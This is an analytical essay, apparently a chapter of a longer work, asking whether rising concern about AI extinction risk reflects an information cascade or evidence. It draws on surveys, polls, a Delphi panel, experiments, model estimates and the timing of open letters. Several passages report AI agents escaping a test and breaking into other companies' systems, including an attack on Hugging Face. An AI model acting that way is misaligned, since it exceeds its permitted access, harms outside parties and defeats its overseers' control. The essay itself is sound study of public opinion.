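In March 2026, about 180 people attended a Harvard book talk by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then discussed objections with Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department for 35 minutes and took audience questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares anonymous answers from the 89 people who completed surveys both before and after the event.

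Survey respondents estimated the probability that AI will cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The average rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, because 54 of the 89 respondents didn't change their answer. Of the rest, 29 raised their estimates and 6 lowered them.

| How much people had heard before | Number | Went up | Went down | Average change, in percentage points |
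|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The talk was mostly alarming, so it doesn't test whether concern survives good news. It did easily change the opinions of people who knew little about the subject. Their confidence also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. The apparent reversal among experts is based on two people.

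Before the talk, people who had heard little about AI risk gave roughly the same estimates as people who had heard a great deal. The newcomers probably didn't base their high estimates on detailed knowledge of the arguments. They may have picked up the view from others, or come to the talk because they were already anxious.

The Harvard audience was far from typical. It started at 50%, while the median AI researcher in the 2023 survey answered a similar question with 5%. The study had no comparison group that heard a different talk, and no later survey to show whether the change lasted. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that attendees may have felt some pressure to report higher numbers, even anonymously, just after a talk about AI as an existential risk.

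### Public concern since 2021

Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans six times whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally.

| When Pew asked | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
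| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Almost all of the rise in concern about AI in Pew's surveys came in the eight months between the second and third. The changes since then are small enough to be sampling error, though Pew summarizes the results by saying that Americans "have grown more concerned about AI over time". The question was worded slightly differently in 2021.

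Concern has stayed near 50% for three years, which suggests that it isn't fragile, but this is weak evidence unless something happened in that time that should have reduced concern. The best candidate is OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025. Many people found the model a smaller advance than they had expected. Some commentators concluded that progress was slowing, and critics of people who fear an AI catastrophe said events had proved the "doomers" wrong.

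Concern was 50% two months before GPT-5's release and 52% ten months after it. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a separate survey from February 2026, found that majorities said AI was advancing too quickly. If GPT-5 persuaded many Americans that progress was stalling, the effect lasted less than six months.

This is still a weak test. Concern could have dropped in the autumn of 2025 and then risen again on alarming news before Pew's next survey. Ten days before the June 2026 survey began, for example, the US government suspended foreign access to two of Anthropic's most advanced models. GPT-5 was also reassuring only about the speed of progress. It gave people no reason to worry less about deepfakes or jobs, which Pew's question also covers. The share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026.

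A flat national figure can also hide shifts that cancel out. Pew Research Center found that concern among young adults was still rising, and in YouGov's polling, liberals and conservatives moved apart on a question about extinction. At most, the Pew series suggests that one disappointing product cannot reverse Americans' general unease about AI.

### Was the earlier dismissal a cascade?

The same test applies to the people who dismissed AI risk. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a possible cascade of refusal among Iowa farmers. Those who took up hybrid corn between 1928 and 1941 did so an average of nine years after first hearing of it, perhaps partly because their neighbours weren't planting it. Bikhchandani and colleagues think new information about how well the corn worked then likely set off a cascade of adoption.

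Researchers who knew of Bostrom's argument in 2014 and ignored it may have resembled those farmers. In the earlier example, everyone starts with a 10% estimate of danger, has a private test that is right 70% of the time, and will sign only above 50%. With only these private tests, nobody ever signs. One alarming public test doesn't change this, because someone whose own test was also alarming reaches only 38%. After a second alarming public test, that person reaches 59% and signs. If the next person's test is alarming too, they also sign, and from then on everyone signs regardless of their own test.

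In this example, dismissal survives the first shock unchanged but can turn into unanimous concern soon after the second. Long-standing dismissal would therefore not show that researchers had strong grounds for it.

The speed of the change in 2023 fits this account. Pew's December 2022 survey began less than two weeks after ChatGPT appeared and found concern almost unchanged from the year before. By the following August, concern had risen 14 points. The letter calling for a pause, Hinton's departure from Google and the one-sentence statement on extinction all came between the two surveys. They showed that prominent people were worried, but didn't report any new experiments.

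But in the same months, millions of people had their first conversation with a capable AI system. That was a large shock, and people who had formed their opinions independently would also have had good reason to change them. A fast reversal is evidence of a cascade only if the news that prompted it was minor.

The public had probably not been dismissing AI risk in the first place, either. In 2021 only 18% of Americans were more excited than concerned about AI, and the largest group felt both equally. Many had probably never thought about extinction from AI. In a July 2023 poll that Kestin and Soares cite, 70% of US voters agreed that reducing this risk should be a global priority. The poll used the wording of a statement published only two months earlier, so there is no previous figure to compare it with.

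The hypothesis is more plausible for AI researchers, who did know the argument. However, they may have stayed silent to protect their reputations rather than because they took one another's silence as evidence. If some were privately worried but afraid of looking foolish, Hinton's warning would have made it safer for them to speak without changing what they believed. AI researchers' median estimates have stayed fairly stable from survey to survey, which fits this explanation somewhat better than a cascade of sincere disbelief.

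The superforecasters' dismissal of AI risk seems unlikely to be a simple cascade. They heard the specialists' best arguments for four months and still put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. If resisting counterarguments counts in favour of the concerned experts, it must count in favour of the superforecasters too. But the superforecasters' agreement may not be fully independent either. They were better than the experts at predicting what superforecasters would say, which Hadshar notes could be because they are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

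## Dependence on public signals

Once a cascade has begun, each person acts only on what others have visibly done, so strong dependence on public signals is one sign of a cascade. But someone who becomes worried after reading a published experiment also depends on a public signal, though they are responding to evidence rather than to other people's actions.

### Conclusions and reasons

When Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about AI, a listener could take away the conclusion that Hinton was worried, or a reason for worry, such as an argument or an experimental result. A listener can check a reason for mistakes, but with only the conclusion can do little more than ask how reliable Hinton is. In the cascade model, people see only each other's actions, so they learn each other's conclusions but not the reasons behind them.

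Checking an argument adds evidence even if the checker has made no new observation. Suppose an argument for AI risk is equally likely to be sound or to have a hidden flaw, nobody rejects a sound argument, and each careful reader has a one in five chance of noticing a flaw. If ten people read it without conferring and none objects, the chance that they would all have missed a real flaw is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, and the probability that the argument is sound rises from 50% to 90%. If only two of them read it and the other eight accepted it because those two had, the probability rises to only 61%.

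People in the AI risk debate can check much more of each other's reasoning and evidence than people in the cascade model can. Anyone can test the logic of Bostrom's argument, although people who find no error may still dispute its premises about future systems. Researchers can repeat experiments on publicly available AI models, but they usually can't repeat a company's tests of a model it hasn't released.

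Published reasons also make no difference to people who haven't read them. A safety researcher may study a paper for a week, while a voter who sees only the headline learns little more than that some researchers are worried. The model's assumption that people don't see the reasons behind others' views can therefore hold for most of the public, even if every argument is free online.

People who worry about AI risk have considered whether this applies to them. In 2019, two members of an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk offered prizes for work on information cascades. One was paying through a forecasting project that aimed, among other things, to help the AI safety and policy communities avoid cascades. They described the problem as people updating on one another's beliefs without sharing what had caused those beliefs. They asked how common this was in intellectual communities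 and how much harm it did, and said they didn't know how to measure it.

One person who replied doubted that copying was usually the main problem. Researchers who average many people's forecasts often get a more accurate result by moving the average further from 50%. This works when forecasters hold different evidence, because each is too cautious without the others' evidence. If they had mostly copied one another, the adjustment would tend to make the average overconfident. This is a good point, but it rests on results from forecasting in general, and nobody can yet score forecasts of human extinction.

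As a remedy, the same person suggested that forecasters report their own model's estimate separately from the estimate they reach after considering the consensus. A forecaster could say, "My model gives 25%, but I average that equally with the consensus of 90%, so my estimate is 57.5%." Readers could then combine the model estimates without counting the consensus repeatedly. Surveys about AI risk normally ask for one number, which mixes the forecaster's own estimate with the consensus.

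### How much a thousand opinions count for

If people's estimates share some of their errors, the number of people overstates how much their average is worth. A standard formula converts it into an effective number of independent opinions:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

where n is the number of people and r is the average correlation between the errors of any two of them. A correlation of 0 means that knowing one person's error gives no clue to another's, and 1 means that everyone makes the same error.

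The formula comes from the variance, a measure of how widely estimates scatter. Averaging n independent estimates divides the variance by n. If each pair of errors has correlation r, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r, because each person's error partly repeats the errors of the n − 1 others. The effective number is how many independent estimates would give an average as reliable as this one.

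For 1,000 people with r = 0.1, the formula gives 1,000 / 100.9, or about 10. The effective number cannot exceed 1/r, however many people join.

| Average correlation of errors | 10 people | 100 people | 1,000 people | 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

An outsider should therefore give more weight to the number of separate groups that are worried than to the number of people. Ten groups of 100 people, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group and none between groups, count as about 20 independent opinions, while 1,000 people in a single group with the same correlation count as about two.

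In the formula, r is the correlation between people's errors, not their opinions. The bystanders on different corners mostly agreed about the traffic light, although their errors were independent. Estimating r therefore requires questions with known answers, because how closely survey answers match doesn't determine it. In the persuasion tournament, experts and superforecasters both underestimated how fast AI would progress, so at least on that subject they erred in the same direction.

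Copying and shared evidence both raise r, and the formula doesn't distinguish between them. It also treats every opinion as equally accurate. This makes little sense once readers can check the reasons, because one who finds a fatal flaw in an argument should outweigh a thousand who accepted it.

### Do researchers know the reasons?

If researchers became concerned by studying the published reasons, those who know the safety literature should hold different views from those who don't. Field asked the 111 experts in the survey described earlier how well they knew four concepts from that literature and whether they agreed with nine statements about AI.

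Those who knew least were also the least concerned. One of the concepts was scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Only 15% of those who knew it at least fairly well agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. Among those familiar with instrumental convergence, 29% thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of the others.

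These differences are based on small numbers. About 25 people knew scalable oversight well, so 15% of them is about four people. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in answers.

Field suggests that much scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, and people who join the safety field may pick up its vocabulary and its conclusions together. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from one fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the survey. Asked whether technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, they averaged 4.7 on a five-point agreement scale, compared with 4.0 for academics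 and 3.7 for people in industry. Because most of them went through the same programme, they probably count as fewer than ten independent opinions.

The 77% of all respondents who agreed with that statement may also have been less worried than the figure suggests. Since 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, at least a fifth must have agreed with both. An expert can think both that colleagues should take a risk seriously and that the people warning most loudly about it exaggerate. Some respondents also seem to have accepted a reason for concern without knowing its name. Most didn't know the term "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that advanced AIs would develop drives for self-preservation and control. They may have worked this out for themselves, or picked it up from colleagues or films.

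Field also tested whether reading a short text changed respondents' views. Each respondent read one of four texts, chosen at random: an excerpt by Stuart Russell, an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy about dangerous technologies, an alarming near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *Wired* article that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people remained at that stage, about 22 per text, so the test could have detected only a large effect.

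Readers received Russell's excerpt best, which could be because of his reputation or his arguments. Several of the published comments did address the reasoning. One respondent objected to treating a trend on a graph as a forecast, because if Moore's law continued forever, transistors would become impossibly small. Someone who objects like this has considered the argument and rejected it, rather than simply repeating other sceptics' opinions.

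### A panel that could see its own answers

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) showed experts both the group's conclusions and reasons for them in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study run in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions several times and sees its members' anonymous answers between rounds. The 272 panellists, from 37 countries, first rated 24 kinds of AI risk in September, generally rating only those they knew about. In October and November they saw charts of the group's ratings along with written comments, and could change their answers.

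The comments were anonymous, so panellists could not defer to a famous colleague, as people do when a cascade has a fashion leader. They could still follow the majority view, which the charts showed, or weigh the reasons given in the comments.

The paper gives no figures for how far ratings moved between rounds, so it doesn't show how much of the final agreement came from seeing the group's answers. The final ratings offer some indirect evidence. Panellists agreed most about who was extremely vulnerable to a risk. For consensus, the study required at least 90% of ratings to fall within one point of the median. Of the cases where the median was "extremely vulnerable", 81% met this standard, compared with 14% of those where it was "moderately vulnerable".

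Panellists still differed sharply, however, over the likelihood of a catastrophe, which the study defined as, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. They disagreed especially about risks without a track record, such as AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones. On average, they gave such systems about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody took extra precautions. If most panellists had wanted to match the group, seeing its ratings should have brought them closer together. A strong pull towards the majority therefore seems unlikely on the question closest to loss of control.

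Panellists may also have kept their original answers because the survey filled in their earlier ratings, which made keeping them easier than changing them. Between the first and last rounds, 58 people dropped out. If those who felt they disagreed with the group were the most likely to leave, some of the agreement on other questions could have appeared without anyone changing their mind.

Some panellists clearly read the comments and argued with them. Others had claimed that bias emerges from choices about data and training, and one panellist called this "a mere hand-waving argument". Another was surprised that more people didn't see a very high risk of toxic content in the arts. The comments panellists read about AI systems with goals of their own included a forecast of sustained cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by 2030 and an objection that AI has no goals and reflects only human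 values.

The feedback included AI-written summaries of the comments. Everyone who rated a given risk could therefore have read the same summary, and a slanted one might have shifted the whole group. This resembles Wang's model, in which many analysts consult one AI forecast.

Saeri and colleagues have published their data. If the files include each round's ratings, other researchers could compare the first and last answers of the 214 people who finished. The most informative cases would be risks where the best comments went against the majority view. Panellists who moved towards the majority on those risks would seem to be copying it, while those who moved towards the comments would seem to be weighing reasons.

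### The same news, two parties

Few members of the public have private evidence about AI, so whether their rising concern is an information cascade depends on how they use public signals. Comparing liberals with conservatives gives some indication of this, because both groups have had access to the same published evidence.

In YouGov's polls, as reported earlier, concern about AI ending humanity rose by 19 points among liberals between 2023 and 2026 but barely changed among conservatives. If most people had judged the new models, experiments and incidents of those years on their merits, concern should have moved in roughly the same direction in both groups.

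Both groups can still be rational. Suppose two people each put the chance of extinction from AI at 10%, then hear an AI executive warn of it. One thinks the executive would be three times as likely to say so if the danger were real, and rises to 25%. The other thinks the executive would say so anyway to attract attention, and stays at 10%. Both have reasoned correctly from what they believe about the executive. But they were weighing the executive's conclusion rather than the evidence behind it, so their disagreement is about how much to trust the executive.

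Republicans and Democrats seem to have diverged in their views of AI companies after the change of government in 2025. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the two parties viewed these companies about equally well in the 2024 Axios Harris reputation poll, but that Republicans have since grown warmer and Democrats much colder. Over the same period, the Trump administration promoted AI and cut back federal oversight. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats are also now more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI. A liberal who has come to distrust both the companies and the government has a reason to expect worse outcomes from AI without having learned anything new about the technology.

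Party still matters less on AI than on most issues. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better than Donald Trump on various issues, Democrats and Republicans were 65 points apart on AI regulation, the smallest gap of any issue tested. The gap was 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy.

The size of the gap also depends heavily on the question.

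| Question | Left-leaning group | Right-leaning group | Gap, in points | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, 2023 | 42% of liberals | 45% of conservatives | −3 | YouGov |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, 2026 | 61% of liberals | 44% of conservatives | 17 | YouGov |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity, September 2026 | 70% of Harris voters | 60% of Trump voters | 10 | The Express Tribune |
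| Pause AI development, September 2026 | 58% of Harris voters | 44% of Trump voters | 14 | The Express Tribune |

Only the two YouGov rows report answers to the same question. The other rows show that many conservatives worry about AI. Six in ten Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that it would destroy humanity, even though Trump had dismissed such fears, so they were evidently not all taking their view from him. Americans did not all follow one run of opinion, so a single national cascade fits these results poorly. Separate herds with different leaders would fit better, and so would people with different values judging the same news.

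### The polls of autumn 2026

Several pollsters questioned Americans within weeks of the September 2026 warnings. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 73% were concerned about human survival, 38% of them very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. In the Politico poll that The Express Tribune reported, 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, for a total of 63%. The two polls agree reasonably well, given that one measured concern and the other the perceived size of the risk. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, which could mean something far short of extinction.

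When Quinnipiac asked people which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Many people who say they worry about AI and human survival may therefore be thinking of terrorists or governments, so not all of that concern should count as belief in loss of control.

An Associated Press and NORC poll, reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), found that about three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Quinnipiac offered people four options for what companies should do, and 30% chose stopping until someone can evaluate the safety of powerful systems, while 47% chose slowing down. Politico asked people to choose between a pause and continued development, and 48% chose the pause. The 18-point difference between 30% and 48% may reflect the options offered rather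 than a difference in concern, since many people who would choose slowing down may pick a pause if slowing down isn't an option.

These polls all came after the warnings, so they can't show whether the warnings raised concern. But Quinnipiac had also asked one of its questions in March, before the warnings. In September, 53% said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. In between, OpenAI's agents had escaped and several industry leaders had called for a slowdown. People's expectations for their own lives don't seem to have depended much on those signals. Their views on human survival may have moved more, but Quinnipiac reported no March figure for that question.

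Most Americans also don't seem inclined to take AI executives at their word. In the September poll, 74% had little or no trust in them. Since 73% were concerned about human survival, at least 47% were both concerned and distrustful. Simple deference to AI executives can't explain that group's concern. They may defer to someone else, such as independent scientists or friends, and distrust of the executives could also be part of what worries them.

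### Experiments that vary the message or the messenger

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), a comparison of expert and public opinion, cites a 2019 paper by Neri and Cozman for the view that experts strongly influence how the public perceives AI risk. The best test of whether people respond to the speaker or to what the speaker says would be an experiment that gives everyone the same statement and randomly varies the name attached to it. The available experiments on AI risk come close to this but don't quite do it.

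The research group AI Impacts ran small polls of about 570 Americans in total, described in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Participants estimated the probability that very advanced AI would lead to extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments, and estimated it again. The argument that experts are worried did worst at raising estimates.

A reader of the results noticed that they may show people adopting the experts' conclusion, even though they look like evidence that the public ignores experts. The argument mentioned that experts put the probability at around 5%, whereas participants' estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%. Someone who moved from 24% towards 5% was following the experts, whose estimate happened to be lower than the participant's own.

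The experiment is also noisy. In the main poll of 500 people, 65% didn't change their answer, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. A control argument, which claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production, was rated the third most "compelling" of the eleven arguments. Such ratings are evidently a poor measure of whether an argument gave people a reason to fear extinction.

The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* measured voters' agreement with quotations from named people. Sixty per cent agreed with Pope Leo XIV that builders of AI must cultivate moral discernment, and 44% agreed with Senator Josh Hawley that AI works against the working man. Voters agreed least with a statement by the investor Marc Andreessen. Because each person's statement was different, voters may have been judging the statement, the speaker or both.

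Other experiments changed only the content. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that messages about existential risk had the least potential to mobilise them, while messages about jobs and children had the most. In a study of more than 10,000 people described in Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*, reading about future catastrophes raised concern about them, though present harms such as job losses and disinformation worried people more. Content alone therefore has some effect on concern. The Harvard talk that Kestin and Soares studied combined the speaker's reputation with nearly an hour of argument and discussion, so its effect could have come from either.

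Researchers have randomised both the content and the source of messages about AI's environmental impact. An experiment on extinction risk could do the same by showing some people Hinton's argument under his name, showing others the argument with no name, and telling a third group only that Hinton is worried. If learning that Hinton is worried moved people as much as reading his full argument did, most of them would be responding to his conclusion rather than his reasoning.

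### What language models repeat

Language models depend on public text more completely than any person does, so they make a useful comparison. Kauk obtained a median estimate of 10% from 241 models that had no web access during the test. This falls between the median of 5% and the mean of 16.2% that AI researchers gave to the same question. A person who has read widely about AI risk and says "10%" may therefore be adding nothing to what is already in print. A reader who blended published views would be likely to give the same figure, even without testing any of them.

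The researchers' answers varied five times as much as the models' did, so the researchers as a group were clearly doing something besides averaging public text. Some of that variation must be noise, but some could reflect private evidence or different judgments of the same arguments. Averaging over public text would largely remove those differences.

Newer models also agree more closely with one another. The standard deviation of their estimates fell from 5.5 percentage points for models released before March 5, 2026 to 3.4 points for later ones, while the estimates themselves did not rise. Kauk points out that this narrowing could simply mean that developers now use more of the same training data or similar alignment methods, although the same pattern among human experts might look like convergence on the truth. If the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.5, all 241 models together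 would provide about as much information as two independent ones.

Surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources appeared in 18% of the models' explanations. Most of the others contained only arguments, and 88% of answers named loss of control as the most likely cause of a catastrophe. But including an argument doesn't show that it produced the number. A model may have picked up "about 10%" from published estimates and added reasons afterwards.

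Some results are harder to explain as repetition. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% among the cheapest models to 13.2% among the most expensive, which tend to be more capable. More capable models may be better at assessing the dangers, or at reproducing what worried experts have written. Longer reasoning barely changed the estimates, but it raised the upper end of the models' plausible range.

Kauk proposes checking whether models give the same estimates when their training data contain no published ones, a test that would be impossible with people. A developer could remove every stated probability of catastrophe and every report that an expert is worried, but keep the arguments and the experiments. If the model still answered about 10%, the published reasons would be enough to produce that figure. If its answer fell to 1% or varied widely between versions, the 10% would mostly have come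 from other people's conclusions.

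## The order and timing of endorsements

Unlike the language models that Kauk questioned, people voice concern on particular dates, after certain events and after certain other people have spoken. The order and dates of their endorsements can therefore suggest what they were responding to.

### What each explanation predicts

In an information cascade, late signatories act on earlier endorsements, so they should have few new reasons. If people are instead responding to the same evidence, endorsements should cluster soon after some event, in no particular order, and people should cite that event. If the evidence is convergent, people who had little contact should become worried at different times and for different reasons.

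The number of new signatures each day should differ too. Suppose an event makes 1,000 people willing to sign a letter, and each day a fifth of those who haven't signed do so. The daily counts start high and fall: 200, 160, 128, 102. Now suppose the letter starts with 10 names and people sign because of the names they see. Each day's new signatures equal 0.8 times the number of signatories so far, times the fraction of the 1,000 who haven't signed. The daily counts then rise before they fall: 8, 14, 25, 43, 72, 114, 163, 198, 183.

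These shapes aren't conclusive. News travels by word of mouth, which can produce a slow start even if nobody copies anybody's opinion. A cascade can also start fast. If people can choose when to sign, whoever has the strongest evidence has the least reason to wait. Once that person has signed, the others may gain nothing by waiting longer, so they may all sign at once.

### Evidence and endorsements, 2022 to 2026

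| Date | Evidence about AI | Endorsements of concern |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | |
| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | Letter calling for a six-month pause |
| May 2023 | | Hinton leaves Google; one-sentence statement on extinction |
| June 2024 | | Letter from current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
| January 2025 | | Steven Adler explains leaving OpenAI |
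| March 2025 | METR reports that models can do hour-long tasks | |
| August 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5, which disappoints many | |
| October 2025 | | Letter calling for a moratorium on superintelligence |
| 7 April 2026 | Anthropic reveals the hacking ability of Claude Mythos | |
| 4 June 2026 | Anthropic reports that Claude writes over 80% of its code | Anthropic calls for a way to coordinate a pause |
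| 21 July 2026 | OpenAI discloses that its agents escaped a test and hacked other companies | |
| 28 July 2026 | | *Pacing the Frontier* |
| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra | |
| 6 September 2026 | OpenAI says it has built an automated research intern | OpenAI's chief scientist warns against continuing at full speed |
| 8–9 September 2026 | OpenAI reveals a proof of a Millennium Prize problem | Jacob Coxon resigns; Evan Hubinger puts the risk of extinction above 10% |
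| 12 September 2026 | | Dario Amodei calls for a slowdown, and other company leaders agree |

The two columns match well in spring 2023, when the pause letter called on companies not to train anything more powerful than the newly released GPT-4. They also match in summer 2026, when *Pacing the Frontier* appeared a week after OpenAI's disclosure. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) traces the momentum behind it to a series of company disclosures that began in April, when Anthropic revealed that Mythos had found security flaws in widely used software that people had missed for nearly two decades.

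Between those periods, the match is poor. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*, 50,000 people signed the October 2025 letter, although the most prominent recent news about AI was that GPT-5 had fallen short of expectations. The June 2024 letter came out of a dispute about secrecy rather than an alarming result. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its organisers, made only one specific complaint in the accompanying press coverage, that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. In an essay that SiliconANGLE (2026) covered in January 2026, Amodei wrote that "doomerism" had peaked in 2023 and 2024, but that the world was considerably closer to real danger in 2026.

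Some of the best evidence about AI comes from gradual trends. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. In March 2025 it reported that this length had reached about an hour, mostly on software tasks, and had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The doubling has since become faster. In June 2026 Amodei also argued from trends, citing more than a decade of data on how models improve with computing power. Such trends supply new evidence every month, so if concern simply followed them, endorsements should have accumulated gradually. Instead they came in bursts, which suggests that something else, such as an incident, an organiser or a famous colleague, determined when people spoke.

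The agent incidents have dates. *AI's manifesto war* (Axios, 2026) reports that by early August both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The incidents are therefore more than one piece of evidence, because two companies saw similar behaviour in different models, although the tests had much in common. Discussion of the incidents didn't always follow new facts. METR published a 91-page report on the attack on Hugging Face, and Platformer describes how two further accounts of the same attack set off a new round of debate within days. One would expect this in an availability cascade, where retelling an event makes the risk seem larger.

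A letter that appears soon after an incident is also weaker evidence of a connection when incidents are frequent. If alarming disclosures arrive at random, once every thirty days on average, an unrelated letter has a 21% chance of appearing in the week after one. If they arrive every ten days on average, which is closer to the rate in summer 2026, the chance is 50%. Suppose a letter prompted by a disclosure would appear within a week 80% of the time. A prompted letter is then 3.8 times as likely as an unrelated one to appear that soon at the lower rate, but only 1.6 times as likely at the higher rate.

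### When the signatories decided

A letter's publication date is a poor guide to when its signatories made up their minds. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports that the Future of Life Institute approached researchers personally about the 2023 pause letter and had hundreds of signatures weeks before publication. The total passed 50,000 within two months. So at most about one signatory in fifty signed by private invitation, and nearly everyone else could see that Elon Musk and many well-known scientists had already signed.

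*Pacing the Frontier* had the opposite pattern. It had 1,134 names on launch day, and its website later showed 1,171. The day after the launch, thezvi counted 1,224, and the programmer Willison had recorded 1,324 by 2 August. About 86% of the 1,324 were on the list when it was first published. The letter then gained 90 names in a day, followed by an average of 25 a day. If the published list had started a wave of copying, the number of new names per day should have risen at first. But organisers have to verify signatures before they publish them, and the keenest people had probably signed already, so the decline doesn't rule out some copying.

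Employees could still have copied colleagues before the launch if they had heard who was signing. But Amodei, a prominent signatory, seems to have held back. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* reports that Amodei's name was missing when the blog's author first saw the letter on launch day, and appeared later. The author suggests that Amodei waited to avoid putting pressure on Anthropic's staff, or that the organisers deliberately didn't ask until publication. Either way, the effect resembles the Sanhedrin's rule that junior judges vote first. The site lists Amodei seventh despite the late addition, so the published order isn't the order of signing.

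Anthropic's employees knew their employer's opinion despite Amodei's delay. The company had publicly called for a coordinated pause mechanism in June, and The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* describes the letter as building directly on that call. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Astral Codex Ten gave a 30% chance to the theory that the two companies were behind the letter and used safety organisations as a front. If that theory is right, some signatures may reflect loyalty to an employer more than evidence about AI.

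Meta's chief scientist signed the letter despite differing with Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, who complained the same day that rival companies' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web. Days earlier, Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI had backed a different letter, promoted by Nvidia's Jensen Huang, that defended AI models anyone can download and modify. Company leaders had seen the same incidents but drew opposing conclusions about what to do. A single industry-wide cascade would not produce two rival letters in a week.

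### Who was asked

Organisers decide who can sign, and this shapes the sequence of endorsements as much as signatories' beliefs do. *Pacing the Frontier* was open only to employees of AI companies, so the absence of university researchers in July 2026 is not evidence of their opinions. The organisers included two non-profits, Encode AI and Guidelight AI Standards, where Adler works. Eighteen months earlier, Adler had called the race to build human-level AI a "very risky gamble" (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*). An early endorser therefore helped to determine when a thousand others could sign.

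By the evening of launch day, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, according to a count that thezvi quotes. The count uses staff numbers from LinkedIn.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were OpenAI's, so OpenAI's staff had the best access to evidence about the attack. If people had signed mainly because of first-hand knowledge of it, OpenAI's staff should have signed at the highest rate. Anthropic's staff signed at three times the rate of OpenAI's, and the reflection problem makes it hard to tell why. Nobody knows how many people at each company were invited to sign, and thezvi thinks the organisers concentrated on senior staff. An invitation list would make it possible to calculate what share of the invited staff at each company signed.

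### The reasons that signatories give

The reasons people give for endorsing a position can show whether later endorsers add anything to earlier ones. Struckman and Kupiec wrote to 143 of the earliest signatories of the pause letter, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority didn't foresee the apocalyptic scenario described in parts of the letter. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line", and another signatory hadn't read the whole text. The respondents signed to make developers, regulators or the public pay attention, and their worries ranged from misinformation and job losses to the environment and the concentration of power.

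The early signatories who were interviewed don't seem to have been part of a cascade. They signed before there was a public list, came from five continents and had varied reasons. But their reasons are convergent evidence only where they support the same claim. If one person signs out of worry about misinformation and another out of worry about job losses, their signatures together aren't evidence that AI could escape human control. The interviews are therefore evidence against both the suspicion that early signatories copied one another and the common impression that they all feared extinction. Only about a quarter of the people contacted replied, so the rest may have been more or less worried about extinction.

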